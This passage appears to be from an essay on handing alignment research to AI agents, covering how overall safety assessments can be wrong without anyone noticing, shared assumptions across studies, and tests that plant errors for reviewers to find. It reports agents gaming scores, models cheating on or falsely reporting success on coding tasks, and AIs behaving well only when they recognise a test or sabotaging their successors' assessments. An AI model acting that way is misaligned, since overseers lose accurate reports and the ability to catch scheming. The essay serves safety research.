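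Like the charity's old projects, these records leave out ideas that everyone dismissed. The most informative cases are therefore those in which most specialists in a field changed their minds. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed stress and acid, and took about a decade to accept the bacterial explanation. An AI that knew only what doctors knew in 1982 and still recommended testing the bacterial explanation would have shown better judgement than most specialists.

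Such a test would be hard to run fairly. A model trained only on text from before 1982 would have much less to learn from than a modern one, so its failure would be weak evidence about modern models. Few reversals are well documented, and the person choosing them would know how each one ended. The test would also have to include ideas that specialists were right to dismiss, because otherwise an AI that always backed the outsider would get full marks.

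## What errors that nobody notices would cost in alignment research

People can often accept the risk of following advice that they cannot confirm. If the oracle is wrong about the enzyme, the charity wastes one grant, and after eight years it learns from a failed drug trial that the advice was bad. It can then trust the oracle less and fund something else.

Much of science corrects its mistakes this way, but Bowkis and colleagues note that it works less well in subjects such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

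In alignment research, the worst mistake would be to conclude that a powerful AI is safe when it isn't. Its developers might then release it, and it could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed the mistake. They can't test the conclusion directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. People who work on making AI more capable don't have this problem, because they can train a model, test it and try again.

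### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for gradually handing alignment research to AI:

1. People build AI agents that can do experimental alignment research, and confirm that these first agents are not scheming.
2. People and agents together study the next, more capable generation and estimate the probability that it is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new generation, which helps to assess its own successor.
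4. People hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

The estimate in the second step is the overall safety assessment. It can be a formal argument, a company's risk report or one person's opinion. It must show that the risk is low and be calibrated. If developers estimated a 1% chance of scheming for each of many AIs, about 1% of them should turn out to be scheming.

Small risks add up over generations of AI. If each generation's assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a scheming AI, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in ten generations is about 18%. One mistake could be enough to compromise later generations, because a scheming AI could sabotage the assessment of its successors.

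The plan could also fail because the first agents are already scheming, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is scheming.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how it trained the current models, and on the results of its tests on them.

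### Judgements that nobody can check directly

A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. One is deciding what the measurements mean. Researchers have to rely on indirect measurements, such as testing an AI's honesty, looking for signs of deception in its internal activity, and trying out their methods on models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far findings from a small model that was trained to lie apply to a large one that may have learned to lie by itself.

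Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could then pass them all.

Even tasks that look well defined require research judgement. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret what the model does. If the agent is trained on ratings from people who share a mistaken idea of what deception looks like, it is likely to learn that idea too.

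The other task is combining the evidence, and recent outside reviews suggest this is hard even for people with good access. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and other problems.

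METR later got extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

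Those reviews were about automated research, whose pace is easier to measure than scheming. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess its reasoning but not the data behind it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

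Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each contain evidence that the next AI is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, a reader who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a safe AI would always produce a favourable result in such a study, and a scheming AI would do so half the time. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the AI is safe, so ten independent ones multiply the odds by 1,024. A reader who began with a 10% risk of scheming would now put it at about 0.01%.

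Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the results would look favourable whether or not the AI was scheming. A scheming AI would then produce ten favourable results with probability

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.201.

A safe AI would produce them with probability 1, so together the papers favour safety by only 1/0.201, or about 5 to 1. The risk falls from 10% to roughly 2.2%, which is about 200 times what the reader thought. This can happen without a mistake in any of the ten papers.

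More papers of the same kind hardly help.

| Favourable papers | Remaining risk if they are independent | Remaining risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.2% |

If s is the chance that the assumption is false, no number of papers can shift the odds towards safety by more than a factor of 1/s. Testing the assumption helps much more than adding papers. If researchers cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would leave a risk of about 0.2%. Using two unrelated assumptions would also help. If five papers rested on each assumption, and each assumption had a 20% chance of being false, the remaining risk would be about 0.6%.

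These calculations require knowing which papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some connections will be unknown and that they can change suddenly. For example, if a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would become unreliable at once. Debate may not solve this, because it usually breaks a claim into logical steps rather than into uncertain pieces of evidence that might all be wrong together.

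The same question arises about Anthropic's four reasons. The company says that each reason on its own makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it presumably combines them to reach its stronger conclusion of "very unlikely". But good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the company would have noticed misalignment in them, and good test results are reassuring only if the tests can reveal it. If the company's methods can't detect some kind of misalignment, neither reason is evidence against that kind.

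### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of the errors in AI research than in human research. Some of these reasons have much better evidence than others.

The first is that developers train agents to satisfy reviewers. If an agent's early work contains 90 mistakes that reviewers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't, training could remove the 90 and leave the 10, and reviewers would then find nothing wrong. There is good evidence that current agents do what earns approval instead of what people wanted. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But the developers caught these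 cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they are extrapolating when they predict that errors will become harder to spot.

There is also fairly good evidence that AIs share mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an experiment in which nine AI judges made so many of the same errors that their votes were about as informative as two independent votes. Human experts share mistakes too, and this experiment doesn't show that AIs share more.

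Agents also produce more research than people can read. Gusev and Bernal Neira asked groups of agents to make progress in six areas of optimisation and physical science, and gave them no scientific ideas. Within a day, the agents in one run had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 potential papers, which the researchers estimated would take them months to review fully. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. It is still a conjecture that so much research would hide complicated connections between papers.

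Bowkis and colleagues support the claim that agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake mainly with an example. An agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Models can also use subtle clues to recognise who wrote a text, so they might detect a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check. This is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often it happens.

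The most speculative reason is that a solution to alignment might depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Mathematicians have already accepted some AI proofs that they do not yet understand, relying on Lean to check them, but no comparable program can check that an AI is not scheming.

### Human mistakes and the cost of waiting

Human research has many of the same faults. Scientists also write to please reviewers and follow the same fashions. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people make undetected errors but claim that AI would make the problem worse, which is only partly supported. A safety assessment with a hidden flaw is just as dangerous if a person wrote it, so these faults are a reason to check human work more carefully rather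 than to check AI work less.

People who know that AI-written papers often contain hidden errors might also give all such papers less weight, even if they can't locate the mistakes. This would slow progress rather than create false confidence. In the example of the ten papers, they would multiply the odds by 5 instead of 1,024. But they would have to guess how likely the shared assumption was to be false. If they guessed 1% when the right figure was 20%, they would put the risk at about 0.1%, which is 18 times too low.

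Experience can correct some safety assessments before a catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This kind of correction works as long as people can recover from the AIs' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about an AI so capable that people might not be able to recover from its first serious mistake.

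Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find, and a less careful developer might release a similar AI first. The second danger grows as progress speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, capabilities advance as much during a six-month safety review as they did during a year-long one before.

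Whether to wait depends on how much risk is left. If the true risk is 2.2%, and six more months of research could remove nearly all of it, waiting would be worthwhile unless it increased other risks by about as much. A developer that had wrongly treated the ten papers as independent would think that waiting could reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, so it would probably go ahead without looking for mistakes.

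### Condensing a body of research

Reviewers could be more thorough if they had less to review. If they asked an agent to pick the ten most important papers out of 10,000, they would have to trust its judgement of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole collection. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the first agent would score.

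The conclusions could be false even if the score were high. If all 10,000 papers relied on the same false assumption, the new studies would probably rely on it too. But people would be more likely to notice the assumption in ten studies they had time to read carefully, and they could then test it. Bowkis and colleagues present this as an idea for future research, so we don't yet know how well it would work.

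They also propose testing how well agents combine related evidence by having them forecast groups of connected events whose outcomes people will learn. For example, two drugs might act on the charity's enzyme and each have a 30% chance of success. If both drugs would work when the enzyme causes the disease and fail when it doesn't, the chance that both succeed is 30%. An agent that treated them as independent would estimate 9%. Scores on many such forecasts would show whether an agent usually allows for shared causes, although it might still fail to do so with evidence about scheming.

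### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Another proposal is to measure how many errors reviewers miss. One team would prompt an agent to plant errors in a body of research, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Researchers have already run simpler tests of this kind on individual papers.

In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

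AI reviewers have found more. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Running the same model again did not uncover more errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For instance, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A safety assessment could have a similar gap if nobody ran an important experiment and no reviewer noticed that it was missing.

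In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. The errors ranged from typos to statements that reversed a cited paper's findings. The best reviewer in astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. Most of the twelve had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors. Access to sources helped in astrophysics, where a system that had to read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors and no other system caught more than 27%.

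The human and AI results come from different papers and involve different errors, so they are not directly comparable. They still support the reply that AI review may catch errors people miss. But AI reviewers may be weakest where they would matter most in a safety assessment. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Zubeldia and colleagues tested only objective errors that a reviewer could point to in the text.

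Planted errors can also help people estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors and 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (14/0.7), and about six have not been found.

Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. If the same papers contained ten more errors of a kind nobody can yet recognise, the estimate would still be six, but the true number would be 16. Nobody can plant a mistake that everyone believes to be true. A team testing reviewers of physics papers in 1870 might have planted wrong signs and faulty measurements, but it would have left in references to the aether because physicists then believed it existed.
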